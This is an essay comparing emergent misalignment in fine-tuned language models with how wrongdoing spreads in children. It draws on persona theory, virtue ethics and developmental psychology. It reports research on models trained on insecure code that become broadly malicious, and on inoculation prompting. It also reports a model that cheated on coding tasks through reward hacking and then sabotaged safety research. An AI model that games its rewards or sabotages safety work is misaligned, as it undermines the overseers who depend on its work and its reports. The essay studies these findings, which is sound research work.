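According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, later training picks out one of the characters a language model already has. On this view, training the assistant to give a particular reply to a request should make it more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request. For example, someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code without saying so is less likely to be an honest helper than someone who doesn't.

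The rule amounts to Bayesian inference. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before fine-tuning the odds are 90 to 9 to 1 that the assistant is a careful, careless or malicious character. Suppose also that, when asked for ordinary code, the careful character writes insecure code 5 per cent of the time, the careless one 50 per cent and the malicious one 80 per cent. Each insecure reply multiplies the three odds by these probabilities, or equivalently by 1, 10 and 16.

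| Insecure replies in a row | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| 2 | 7% | 72% | 21% |
| 5 | under 1% | 46% | 54% |
| 10 | under 1% | 8% | 92% |

Carelessness explains one or two insecure replies better than malice does. Malice becomes the better explanation only when a long series of replies is insecure throughout, because a careless programmer would have got some of the code right by luck. In the experiment, all 6,000 replies were insecure.

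Now suppose that the user asks for insecure code to show to a class, and that each of the three characters would supply it 95 per cent of the time. Each reply multiplies all three odds by the same number, so they are still 90 to 9 to 1 after ten replies or 6,000. Developers use this in inoculation prompting, where they tell a model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable.

The table leaves out a fourth character, who is malicious about code and kind about everything else. This character writes insecure code just as often as the wholly malicious one, so insecure replies, however many there are, don't change how likely one is relative to the other. If the wholly malicious character was a hundred times as likely at the start, it is still a hundred times as likely at the end. Evans gives much the same reason in the interview with Qureshi. An assistant that is ethical except when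 it writes Python would be very strange, and the model's training text contains hardly anyone like it.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) offer some direct evidence that being bad in general was easier for their model to learn than one narrow kind of bad behaviour. They taught the model the narrow behaviour alone by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour elsewhere, then compared this solution with the broad one. The broad solution fitted the training examples better, held up better when they disturbed the model's internal state, and had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text. A child, who has read far less, may find other things easy to learn.

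Soligo and colleagues also note that a pre-registered survey of experts had failed to predict emergent misalignment. The persona account makes the result look almost obvious, but it was proposed after the result was known, so it needs to predict something new.

This explanation has had some success with models trained on harmless data. Evans and his team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer and a favourite soup. Each fact is true of many people, but together they fit Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, though the training examples contained no politics or bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds and then said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The theory that training on bad behaviour simply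 leads to more bad behaviour would not have predicted either result.

### Why doesn't the model learn the narrow lesson?

According to the size principle, a child who hears scoldings only for broken promises should infer the narrower rule, because the child would have heard other scoldings if a wider rule were in force. This reasoning doesn't apply to the insecure-code examples, although the broad lesson the model drew from them seems to contradict the principle. The requests were all about code, so even a wholly malicious assistant would have had no opportunity to recommend a hitman. The absence of such recommendations therefore gave the model no evidence for a narrower rule.

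If this is right, adding examples of good behaviour on other subjects should narrow what the model learns. Dubiński and colleagues found that it does. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80 per cent of them normal and 20 per cent for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no bad answers to the usual test questions. But 9 per cent of its answers were bad when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4 per cent were bad when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry.

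Training on insecure code gave a similar result. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code and 10 per cent were helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave bad answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But when a template made the questions look like coding tasks, a quarter of the answers were bad. With the template, 22 per cent were still bad when only 20 per cent of the training examples were insecure code.

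A child's life is more like these mixtures than like a set of 6,000 misdeeds and nothing else. A girl who lies about brushing her teeth probably tells the truth about what she had for lunch and where she left her shoes. If she learned as GPT-4o did, her parents should expect trouble mainly in similar situations, such as other dull chores that nobody checks, and might see none elsewhere.

### What changes inside the model?

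Wang and colleagues looked for the internal steps using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training, picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and turned each one up artificially. Ten had a strong effect on misbehaviour. The most powerful, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text to the words of morally dubious characters, including war criminals and the villains of stories.

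Turning this feature up made the original GPT-4o misbehave without any bad training. Turning it down in the badly trained models reduced their misbehaviour, almost to nothing in the model trained on insecure code but less in one trained on bad legal advice. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Turning up a single one could make an aligned model misbehave in as many as 62 per cent of its answers. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates such features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

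This is good evidence of a mechanism in models, but the mechanism depends on villains that the model learned about from its training text.

However, the internal change seems to depend partly on the kind of training data. Soligo and colleagues found that different kinds of bad training change a model's internal activity in the same direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found the same for datasets of advice or chat, but not for code. They identified the direction in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model's rate of bad answers rose from 4 to 15 per cent. If both models had adopted the same evil character in the same way, the rate should have fallen.

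Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tried to train character directly. A latent variable is something unobserved that accounts for many things we can observe. They kept users' questions about health, careers and cars the same, but had a model write the replies in the manner of an evil character. Two small models trained on these replies became far more malicious than models trained on merely incorrect advice, which hardly misbehaved. This is unsurprising, because the evil replies were themselves malicious. A more useful finding is that incorrect advice lowered the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge, while the evil replies left them almost unchanged, so a model can evidently become malicious without becoming less competent.

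### Does good conduct spread too?

If training selects a character, training a model on one narrow kind of good behaviour should improve its behaviour generally. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested this on Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. They began with a version trained only to be helpful, and more than 90 per cent of its replies in their safety tests were unsafe. They wrote four sets of principles. The first was based on the consequences of acts, the second on duties that hold whatever the consequences, and the third on the virtues of a good character. The fourth described an assistant that lets humans set all its goals. A larger model rewrote the unsafe replies to fit each set.

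Each narrow training set had 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful replies and half rewritten replies to a single kind of harmful request, either for harassment or for help with something illegal. All the resulting models became much safer on a test that also covered weapons, cybercrime and misinformation. Even the worst model's rate of unsafe replies fell by about 56 percentage points. The models also improved on subjects that the researchers had filtered out of the training examples.

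A model could do well here just by learning to refuse, since refusing to help with harassment is not very different from refusing to help with a weapon. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore asked the models whether they endorsed 360 statements about ethics. Those with consequentialist training agreed more with consequentialist statements and less with statements about strict duty, and those with duty-based training did the opposite. Learning only to refuse wouldn't teach a model to favour one moral theory. The subordinate models fitted the pattern less clearly, and we can learn little from the virtuous ones, because the original model already agreed with virtue ethics. The experiment also covers just one small model and two kinds of narrow training.

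A model that has gone bad can appear to recover after very little retraining. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of research by Wang and colleagues, 120 examples of secure code brought the insecure-code model back to zero bad answers. Two later results make this weaker evidence that a bad character is easy to reform. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues saw a similar recovery after about 40 examples of sound financial advice, and the model then seemed to resist going bad again. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths equal, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could go bad again. Dubiński and colleagues gave an insecure-code model up to 10,000 good examples. It behaved well on the standard questions but still gave malicious answers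 to questions that looked like coding tasks.

Evans expects good training to generalise much as bad training does. The difference, he says, is that almost any of the many kinds of bad behaviour will count as misalignment, whereas developers want one quite specific kind of good behaviour every time.

### Is it really about character?

The simplest rival explanation is that fine-tuning wears away a model's safety training and exposes the behaviour it had suppressed, but this can't be the main cause, though it may add to the problem in some models. If it were the main cause, the lesson for parents would be to keep reminding children of what they had been taught. The model fine-tuned on secure code had as much extra training and stayed well behaved. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, which had no safety training to lose. It answered everything with code, so they embedded the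 test questions in a request for a small web application. It gave many malicious answers after training on insecure code and few after training on secure code. Wang and colleagues also found the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

Afonin and colleagues propose that models learn both to be safe and to continue the pattern in front of them, and that the two can conflict. When they told Gemini 3 Pro to put safety first, its rate of harmful answers after 16 misconceptions fell from 24 to 1 per cent. When they told it to put the pattern first, the rate rose to 41 per cent. This explains when a model follows the bad pattern, but not why a false belief about curses and a plan to gamble away one's savings should count as the same pattern. Something like a character still seems necessary to explain that.

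Li and colleagues make the most serious challenge. They conclude that bad training doesn't give a model a general evil persona. Before any bad training, they measured how far a model's internal activity for each of 822 questions from real users lay from the average for the training examples. After the training, questions closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the closer question always drew the more harmful answer. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, roughly halved the effect although the content stayed the same. When they instead instructed models to be evil, distance made no consistent difference. They also warn against explaining the effect in human terms.

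They are right that a uniformly evil character would not behave like this. But distance from the training data only predicts where the harm will appear. It doesn't explain why the training causes harm at all. Secure code is presumably about as far from a question about a husband as insecure code is, yet training on it does no damage. A character that emerges more in some situations than in others would fit both their results and those from the poisonous recipes.

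Another experiment is harder to explain. A researcher fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, on 200 answers that were harmless but all about excrement. For instance, the model learned to mention dog mess when asked what you might find on a pavement. It then occasionally gave harmful answers to the standard questions, such as advice to mix household cleaning products, and did so more often than a model trained on ordinary answers to the same training questions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the crude answers were much further from what the model would normally have written, and so changed it more. Li and colleagues also used a dataset of odd but innocent tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and training on it also produces some misalignment.

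Defenders of the persona account can reply that someone who brings excrement into every answer is a little more likely than average to give dangerous advice. That may be true, but an account that can explain this result could explain almost any other. Models may instead learn what is normal and what is good together, so that training them strongly away from one also moves them away from the other. By contrast, sensible parents don't see a seven-year-old's amusement at excrement as a step towards harming people.

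## In people, does one kind of wrongdoing lead to others?

Parents sometimes fear that lying will lead to something worse, and some ancient philosophers would have taken that fear seriously. Dan Kagan-Kans's New York Times essay *How 6,000 Bad Coding Lessons Turned a Chatbot Evil* (March 2026) relates the change in the model's character in the insecure-code experiment to questions philosophers have asked since Plato and Aristotle, according to a summary by Writing, Rhetoric, and AI. A trade-press column, *Sorry Charlie StarKist Wants AI With Good Taste*, makes the connection more explicit. Citing the view of Plato, Aristotle and Aquinas that the virtues are interconnected, it concludes that the model had acquired a bad disposition, not just a bad habit.

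The ancient thesis that a person has either all the virtues or none is narrower than it sounds, and it isn't really about lapses. If the virtues do depend on one another in this way, a lapse in a child's honesty might endanger her fairness and courage too.

### Must someone with one virtue have them all?

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates asks Protagoras, a professional teacher of virtue, whether virtues such as justice, temperance and holiness are like the parts of a face, each with its own function, or like pieces of gold, which differ only in size. Protagoras says they are like the parts of a face. Socrates then asks whether someone who has one virtue must have them all. Protagoras says no, because many people are brave but unjust, and many are just but not wise.

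Socrates tries to change Protagoras's mind by arguing that courage is a kind of knowledge. He says that nobody willingly chooses what they believe is the worse of two options. The two men agree that going to war is honourable, and that what is honourable is also good and pleasant. A coward who refuses to go must therefore not know what is good for him. Socrates concludes that cowardice is ignorance of what is and isn't dangerous, and courage is knowledge of it. If every virtue is knowledge in this way, it is hard to see how a person could have one and lack the others.

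The argument is weakest in its claim that nobody knowingly does the worse thing. Socrates admits that most people disagree and think anger, pleasure or fear can overpower what a person knows. For example, a girl who skips brushing her teeth usually knows she should brush them.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says Socrates was wrong to think the virtues are forms of practical wisdom but right to think they require it. Practical wisdom is the ability to work out what to do in a particular situation, given good aims. It requires cleverness, which is skill in reaching whatever goal one has, but a clever person with bad goals doesn't have practical wisdom. *The unity of virtues in Plato and Aristotle*, a 2023 thesis from St Andrews, describes Aristotle's view as a theory in which practical reason has its proper role but depends on the rest of the soul working well.

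Aristotle also distinguishes natural virtue from virtue in the strict sense. Some children are bold or fair-minded from birth, but without reason these qualities can do harm, just as a strong body that moves without sight may fall heavily. A person can have one natural virtue without the others, but every virtue in the strict sense requires practical wisdom, and whoever has practical wisdom has all of the strict virtues.

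*Aristotle's Attainable and Attributable Phronimos* (Drefcinski, 2025) draws on the philosopher Daniel Russell to explain why practical wisdom would bring every virtue with it. A kind person begins with a vague aim, to be kind, and has to decide what that means in a given situation. The decision often involves other virtues. For instance, a teacher who wants to be kind to a pupil who missed a deadline has to think about the pupils who stayed up late to meet it. If she has no sense of fairness, she will misjudge what kindness requires.

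Many philosophers doubt the doctrine that the virtues are united. Drefcinski quotes Peter Geach, who called it "odious and preposterous" because a person can be brave but intemperate. Neera Badhwar thinks the virtues are united only within an area of life, so someone might be virtuous at work but not at home. Russell defends the doctrine as an ideal but finds it "wildly implausible" as a description of actual people. Drefcinski thinks real people can meet the standard, since virtue comes in degrees and a person may have more courage than temperance. This makes the doctrine easier to believe but less useful for predicting what a person will do.

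None of these versions predicts emergent misalignment. By Aristotle's reasoning, a liar lacks full practical wisdom and so isn't fully brave either. It doesn't follow that she is a coward, let alone that she would advise a stranger to hire a hitman. In *Book 4* of the *Ethics*, Aristotle also lists ways of being too angry, such as with the wrong people, too quickly or for too long, and says that no one has all of these faults because "evil destroys even itself". And a seven-year-old has only the natural virtues, which he thought a person could have some of without the others. Even if he was right about adults, her parents couldn't use his argument to judge the toothbrush case.

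The experiments also didn't measure practical wisdom, on which his argument depends. Betley and colleagues counted harmful answers. Del Pinal and colleagues based their principles of virtue on Aristotle's ethics, but one of their test statements is about striving to develop honesty, courage and compassion, and someone could agree with it without knowing what to do about the late homework.

*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) comes closer. It presents seven everyday dilemmas, including a spreadsheet error and a request for a favour, and has people and models rank five responses to each from most to least ethical. Separate rankings represent practical wisdom, justice, truthfulness, courage and temperance. Aristotle would probably have said that this tests understanding, which only judges, whereas practical wisdom directs action. But a researcher could give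 a model these dilemmas before and after training it on insecure code, and see whether its judgement gets worse along with its conduct. Its judgement might not get worse, since the models that Su and colleagues trained on evil replies kept almost all their general knowledge. This sounds much like what Aristotle called cleverness, used for bad ends.

### Do the same people do different wrong things?

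Psychologists' best-known evidence that one kind of wrongdoing leads to others is that different kinds tend to occur in the same people. In *Structure of Problem Behavior in Adolescence and Young Adulthood*, Donovan and Jessor (1985) found that young people who engaged in any one of problem drinking, marijuana use, delinquency or early sex were more likely to engage in the others. A single underlying factor could account for the correlations. Osgood and colleagues (1988), in *The Generality of Deviance in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, also found a general tendency, but it left much of the variation in each behaviour unexplained.

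Pupils who skip school can be more likely to shoplift even if skipping school doesn't lead to shoplifting. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pupils are impulsive. Each impulsive pupil has a 50 per cent chance of skipping school and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of shoplifting. For the other 800, each chance is 10 per cent. On average, 180 pupils will skip school, and 58 of them, or 32 per cent, will also shoplift. Among the 820 who don't skip school, 15 per cent will shoplift. The rates differ because impulsive pupils are more likely to do both, so keeping every pupil in school would not reduce shoplifting in this example.

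Personality researchers have found a similar pattern in adults. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2018), in *The Dark Core of Personality*, gave questionnaires to more than 2,500 people to measure nine unpleasant traits, including narcissism, psychopathy, spitefulness and sadism. People who scored high on one tended to score high on the rest. Moshagen and colleagues attribute this to a common core, which they define as a tendency to pursue one's own benefit at other people's expense, together with beliefs that justify doing so.

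This is decent evidence that bad traits cluster, though people who are frank about their faults would also score high on all nine traits. It is hardly evidence that one bad trait leads to others, because the study did not make people more spiteful and test whether they also became more sadistic.

A common factor is also easy to misinterpret. Donovan and Jessor thought theirs might reflect unconventionality, which is not the same as vice, since adults forbid adolescents to do many things that adults do themselves. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, makes a similar point about models. Its page *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* accepts that good behaviours go together in current models, but doubts that whatever unites them is real goodness. The common factor might, for example, involve giving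 too much weight to social consensus.

The clustering does suggest how such a change could happen in a model. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the insecure-code model as having turned against norms in general, and adds that people really do this. Some people may, but a model could have learned the pattern from text about people who never changed. Someone who learns that one of the imaginary pupils skips school should think it more likely that he also steals. If a model makes the same inference about the character it is playing, and then acts as that character would, a correlation across people has become a change within one model. A boy who skips school doesn't have to infer his own character in this way.

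### What did children do when they had several chances to cheat?

Questionnaires and reputations can exaggerate how consistent people are, so it is better to watch what they do. Hartshorne and May did this with nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). In one test, they secretly copied pupils' answers before returning the papers with a key for the pupils to mark themselves, and counted any improvement as cheating. In another, children had to put dots inside small circles with their eyes shut, which hardly anyone can do without peeking. Other tests gave them chances to lie, steal coins, or exaggerate their athletic results.

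On average, a child's honesty on one kind of test had a correlation of only about 0.23 with their honesty on another. If half the children cheated on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that about 62 per cent of those who cheated on the first also cheated on the second, compared with 38 per cent of those who had been honest. Children were far more consistent when the situation stayed the same. Copying from an answer key on one version of a test had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with copying on another version given months apart. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn particular habits in particular situations and don't have a general trait of honesty.

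Later researchers thought that this went too far. Burton (1963), in *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered*, reanalysed the more reliable tests and found that a general factor accounted for 35 to 43 per cent of the variation. A low correlation between single tests is also compatible with quite a stable trait, because any one occasion depends so much on chance. When single tests correlate at *r* on average, the expected correlation between the totals of two sets of *k* tests is

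*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If single tests correlate at *r* = 0.23, two sets of nine should correlate at about 0.73. So a teacher can make a useful prediction about a child's general honesty after watching her on many different occasions, but can't tell much about whether she will cheat at running from catching her cheating in spelling.

Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of good and bad examples misbehaved far more on questions that resembled the bad ones. This is rather similar to the patterns Hartshorne and May and Badhwar described in people, but the similarity is only in behaviour. The models had been trained on bad examples, whereas the schoolchildren were tested with whatever honesty they already had.

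### How much depends on the situation?

In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris used results like these to argue that most people lack the broad virtues Aristotle described and have at best local traits, such as honesty in examinations. This view, known as situationism, also rests on experiments in which a trivial circumstance changes how people act. In the most famous, Darley and Batson's *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), 40 trainee clergymen on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who were late.

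A trainee who is late has a reason to hurry because people are waiting for him, so his lateness isn't morally irrelevant. Other experiments avoid this problem by using circumstances that are morally irrelevant. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, mention findings that people help more when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less when a lawnmower is running nearby. They note that critics either question such experiments or reply that a sensible account of character should allow for circumstances.

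Situationists also sometimes fail to distinguish a situation's effect on average behaviour from differences between people, though the two can vary separately. Noise from a lawnmower might make everyone a little less helpful and still leave the most helpful person in the street more helpful than her neighbours. The noise would then affect average behaviour, while the differences between people would depend on their characters. The low correlations that Hartshorne and May found are therefore better evidence against broad traits than experiments showing that a situation changes average behaviour.

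Shaw and colleagues tested whether irrelevant circumstances affect models too. They collected 60 short texts and pictures, some pleasant (a picnic), some neutral (someone getting ready for work) and some unpleasant (a foul smell). They left out anything as serious as a death in the family, because it might excuse a person from ordinary duties. Then they placed each item before a moral question and measured how it changed the probabilities of the model's possible answers.

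Irrelevant text had a considerable effect on all four models tested. On difficult dilemmas, it changed the probability of choosing a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. Even when the right answer was obvious, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant text made one small Llama model about 30 points less likely to choose it. Most of that drop can't have been due to the unpleasantness, because no model did more than 9 points worse after unpleasant text than after neutral text. Apparently almost any extra text would have caused most of it.

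In another test, the mood of the text clearly mattered. Google's small Gemma model was 48 points more likely to call other people's everyday conduct wrong after unpleasant text than after no text, and 53 points more likely than after neutral text. The models' verdicts also shifted on longer stories from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, but not in a consistent direction.

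Three of the four models were very small, so the figures may not hold for today's best models. They are still a reason to be careful with the word "character". If a foul smell can change a model's moral verdicts, a difference between two models on one set of questions is weak evidence that they differ in any broad or lasting way. The same applies to a difference between two children who have each been observed facing only one temptation.

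### Does one wrong act change the person who does it?

Only evidence of change within one person matches what Betley and colleagues did, and there is much less of it. *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro, Ariely and Sharot, 2016) is a partial match. Adults looked at a jar of pennies and advised an unseen partner, who had a poorer view, on how much money it held. In some rounds they could gain at the partner's expense by exaggerating. Their exaggerations started small and grew over the experiment. When only the partner stood to gain, the lies didn't grow.

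Some participants did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, fell with each repeated lie, and the more it fell, the more the next lie tended to grow. One plausible explanation is that lying feels bad at first and people get used to it.

This is a change within people, and a parent could reasonably worry about it. But the participants only told bigger lies of the same sort about the same jar. Garrett and colleagues didn't test whether they became more willing to steal or to lie to their friends. The suggested mechanism, fading guilt, is also quite different from the one proposed for models, in which a model infers a malicious character from its training examples. It can do that without having felt bad about the first example. If lying does spread in people because guilt fades, we couldn't have learned that from the experiments on models.

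Research on moral licensing seems to suggest the opposite, that a good deed can make a bad one more likely. In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) had students write a story about themselves using either flattering words such as "generous" and "kind" or unflattering ones such as "greedy" and "selfish". They then invited each student to give to charity. Students who used the flattering words gave about $1 on average, while those who used the unflattering words gave more than $5. On the persona account, a language model that had just described itself as greedy would be expected to go on being greedy.

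*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who had just done or recalled something good would behave worse than about 62 per cent of people who hadn't. *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected for journals' preference for studies that find an effect. One method reduced the estimate to 0.18 and another to roughly zero. Three earlier attempts to repeat the findings of Sachdeva and colleagues had also failed. Licensing is probably weak if it exists at all, so it is a poor reason to deny that conduct spreads, though a somewhat better reason not to assume that people take each act as evidence of their character and then live up to it, as models do on the persona account.

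The closest human parallel to the insecure-code experiment is *The counterfeit self* (Gino, Norton and Ariely, 2010), in which people wore designer sunglasses that they believed were either genuine or fake. One of its four experiments assigned the supposed fakes at random. People who wore supposed fakes cheated more on several unrelated tasks and were more inclined to think other people unethical. Gino and colleagues' explanation, that wearing a fake makes people feel less authentic, closely resembles the persona account of models.

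Surprising results from this group, including the sunglasses study, should count for little unless independent researchers can reproduce them. Harvard investigators concluded in 2023 that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, one of them written with Ariely, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino and Ariely both deny falsifying data, and the misconduct findings don't show that anything is wrong with the sunglasses data. Many Co-Authors, a project for people who have published with Gino, asks them whether she was involved in collecting the data for each study and lets them report plans to replicate it.

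Even a successful replication would differ greatly from the experiments on models. The participants wore the glasses briefly because an experimenter had given them out, whereas the models were trained on thousands of examples of harming strangers. Cheating a few minutes later also wouldn't show that anyone had changed permanently. It might be closer to the temporary effect that Afonin and colleagues saw in models.

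Nobody seems to have run a direct human version of Betley and colleagues' experiment since they reported it. Such a study would have to randomly assign people either to practise one kind of dishonesty or to do the same task honestly, then present both groups with temptations quite unlike that task days or weeks later. Ethics committees should not approve such a study on seven-year-olds.

An experiment that trained children to be honest would be easier to defend than one that trained them to cheat. Some classes, chosen at random, could spend a term marking their own spelling tests and be rewarded for accurate marking, while teachers marked the tests in the other classes. Observers who didn't know which class a child came from could then record who admitted to being out in playground games. If the children who had practised honest marking also played more honestly, practice in one kind of honesty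 would have changed how they behaved in another. If they were more honest only when marking spelling tests, parents would have less reason to worry that one small lie leads to others.

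## Does it matter what the learner takes an act to mean, or is told about the reasons?

If practice in honest marking made children more honest in the playground, it might do so only for those who thought they had chosen to be honest. A girl who marks her spelling accurately to earn a sticker has less reason to think of herself as honest. The apparent reason for an act also seems to matter when training language models. Betley and colleagues' model did not become broadly malicious when the users in its training examples had asked for the insecure code. Alignment researchers have since based a training method on that result.

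### Asking for the bad behaviour

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on thousands of solved coding problems, but many of the solutions cheat. They return the right answer to the one test shown and would fail any other. Correcting them all would be expensive, so she instead adds a line to every request, asking for code that works only on the test shown. She fine-tunes the model on these requests and solutions in the usual way, then leaves the line out when people start using the model.

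This method is called inoculation prompting, and two teams described it in the same month. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with such a line cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than one trained on the same solutions without it.

The clearest demonstration concerns writing style rather than morals. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns to do both. When every training request included the line "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English, though still often in capitals.

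Tan and colleagues then tried the method on insecure code, with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model still learned to write insecure code, but it hardly ever gave malicious answers to other questions. A line that mentioned writing code but no fault in it didn't help, so the meaning of the line matters. They also taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as a plain statement about Spanish. A similar test with Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

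Wichers and colleagues tested the method on cheating code, misleading restaurant reviews, flattery about maths answers and rude replies on an internet forum. Instructions that asked for the bad behaviour worked much better than unrelated ones. In general, the better an instruction brought out the behaviour before training, the better it prevented the model from learning it. But the wording could matter in ways that are hard to explain. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

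Both teams explain the effect by how much the model has left to learn. If a model gives the next piece of a training example the probability *p*, the training step pushes up that piece's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1 per cent without the extra line and 95 per cent with it. The line then cuts the push from 0.99 to 0.05, about a twentieth of its original size. Because the line already makes the Spanish word likely, training changes little that could carry over to requests without the line.

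The method also seems to work when a model learns to cheat by trial and error. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model had gone from cheating on coding tasks to sabotaging safety research. When they repeated the reinforcement learning with a line saying that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misconduct mostly disappeared. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same with a different model and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. Models trained with the line cheated nearly every time, but did about as well on tests of wider misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat.

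A replication at the UK AI Security Institute was less encouraging. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained a small model under six framings, and on two of their tests the worst misconduct came from models trained with the inoculating lines. But they ran each framing only once, and cheating didn't reliably lead to wider misconduct in their models, so there was little for the method to prevent.

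### "You're the kind of person who helps"

Psychologists were changing what children thought their own acts meant long before this. Grusec and Redler (1980), in *Attribution, Reinforcement, and Altruism*, had children win marbles in a game and encouraged them to give some to poor children. An adult then told some of them that they must be the kind of person who likes to help, and told others only that giving the marbles was a nice thing to do. Among eight-year-olds, the first group later helped more with quite different tasks, such as making drawings for children in hospital. For five-year-olds, neither remark had much effect beyond the original task, and for ten-year-olds, both did. One plausible reason is that five-year-olds don't yet think of themselves as having lasting traits, while ten-year-olds can infer the trait from praise for the act.

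Bryan, Master and Walton (2014), in *"Helping" Versus "Being a Helper"*, found an effect in younger children with a smaller change. Children between three and six heard an adult talk either about helping or about being a helper. Those who heard the noun were more likely to stop playing and help the adult tidy up. In a follow-up, *Asking Children to "Be Helpers" Can Backfire After Setbacks* (Foster-Hanson and colleagues, 2018), four- and five-year-olds tried to help and things went wrong. Those who had been asked to be helpers then helped less than those who had been asked to help. An early study of American adults reported that asking them about being a voter, rather than about voting, raised turnout. A much larger experiment by Gerber and colleagues in 2016 found no effect, so the noun itself deserves little weight.

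Jonathan Freedman's forbidden-toy study, *Long-Term Behavioral Effects of Cognitive Dissonance* (1965), tested the opposite case, in which a child has an obvious outside reason for behaving well. A man showed boys of about seven to ten several toys, including an attractive battery-powered robot, and told them that it was wrong to play with the robot. He also warned some of them that he would be very angry if they did, and would have to do something about it. After he left the room, nearly all the boys in both groups did not play with the robot.

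Some weeks later a woman seemingly unconnected with him let the same boys play with any of the toys. About 70 per cent of those who had heard the severe threat now played with the robot, compared with about 30 per cent of those who had heard the mild one. Freedman argued that a boy who avoids the robot after only a mild threat needs some other reason for having done so, and concludes that he thinks playing with it is wrong. When the man had stayed in the room, so that his presence explained the boys' restraint, the severity of the threat made no difference later.

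Mark Lepper's *Dissonance, Self-Perception, and Honesty in Children* (1973) bears more directly on whether good conduct in one situation carries over to another. He used either a mild or a severe threat to keep seven- and eight-year-olds from playing with a toy. About three weeks later, they played a game in which they could win prizes by lying about their scores. Those who had obeyed the mild threat cheated less than those who had obeyed the severe one. This is a rare study that randomly assigned children to different experiences of resisting temptation and then found a difference in another kind of good conduct.

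### Does "you were told to" work the same way in both?

Freedman's explanation and inoculation prompting share the principle that the more the situation accounts for an act, the less the act changes whoever did it. This protects the learner when the act is bad, but it also means a good act teaches less. The principle explains why a mother who asks her daughter to keep quiet about a surprise party, and even to fib about it, probably isn't teaching her to lie.

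The likeness weakens when we compare what the learners were told. Tan and colleagues made a model less malicious by telling it, throughout training, that it was malicious. The developer deletes that line after training, but Grusec and Redler's results suggest that a child who is told what kind of person she is will carry the description into the next situation. A sensible parent therefore wouldn't tell a child that she is malicious in order to make her kinder.

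The timing also differs. In Grusec and Redler's study, the adult spoke after the children had given away their marbles, and the remark changed what the giving meant to them. A language model predicts each word only from the words before it, so an inoculating line has to come before the reply. A comment placed afterward can't affect how well the model predicted the reply, and so can't reduce what the model learns from it.

 

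Grusec and colleagues (1978) tested this more directly in people in *Modeling, Direct Instruction, and Attributions*. They got children to share their winnings, then gave them different explanations of why they had shared. Among children who had copied a generous adult, those told they had shared because they liked helping later gave more than those told they had shared because it was expected of them. When the adult had instructed them to share, the explanation made little difference, perhaps because the children already knew why they had shared.

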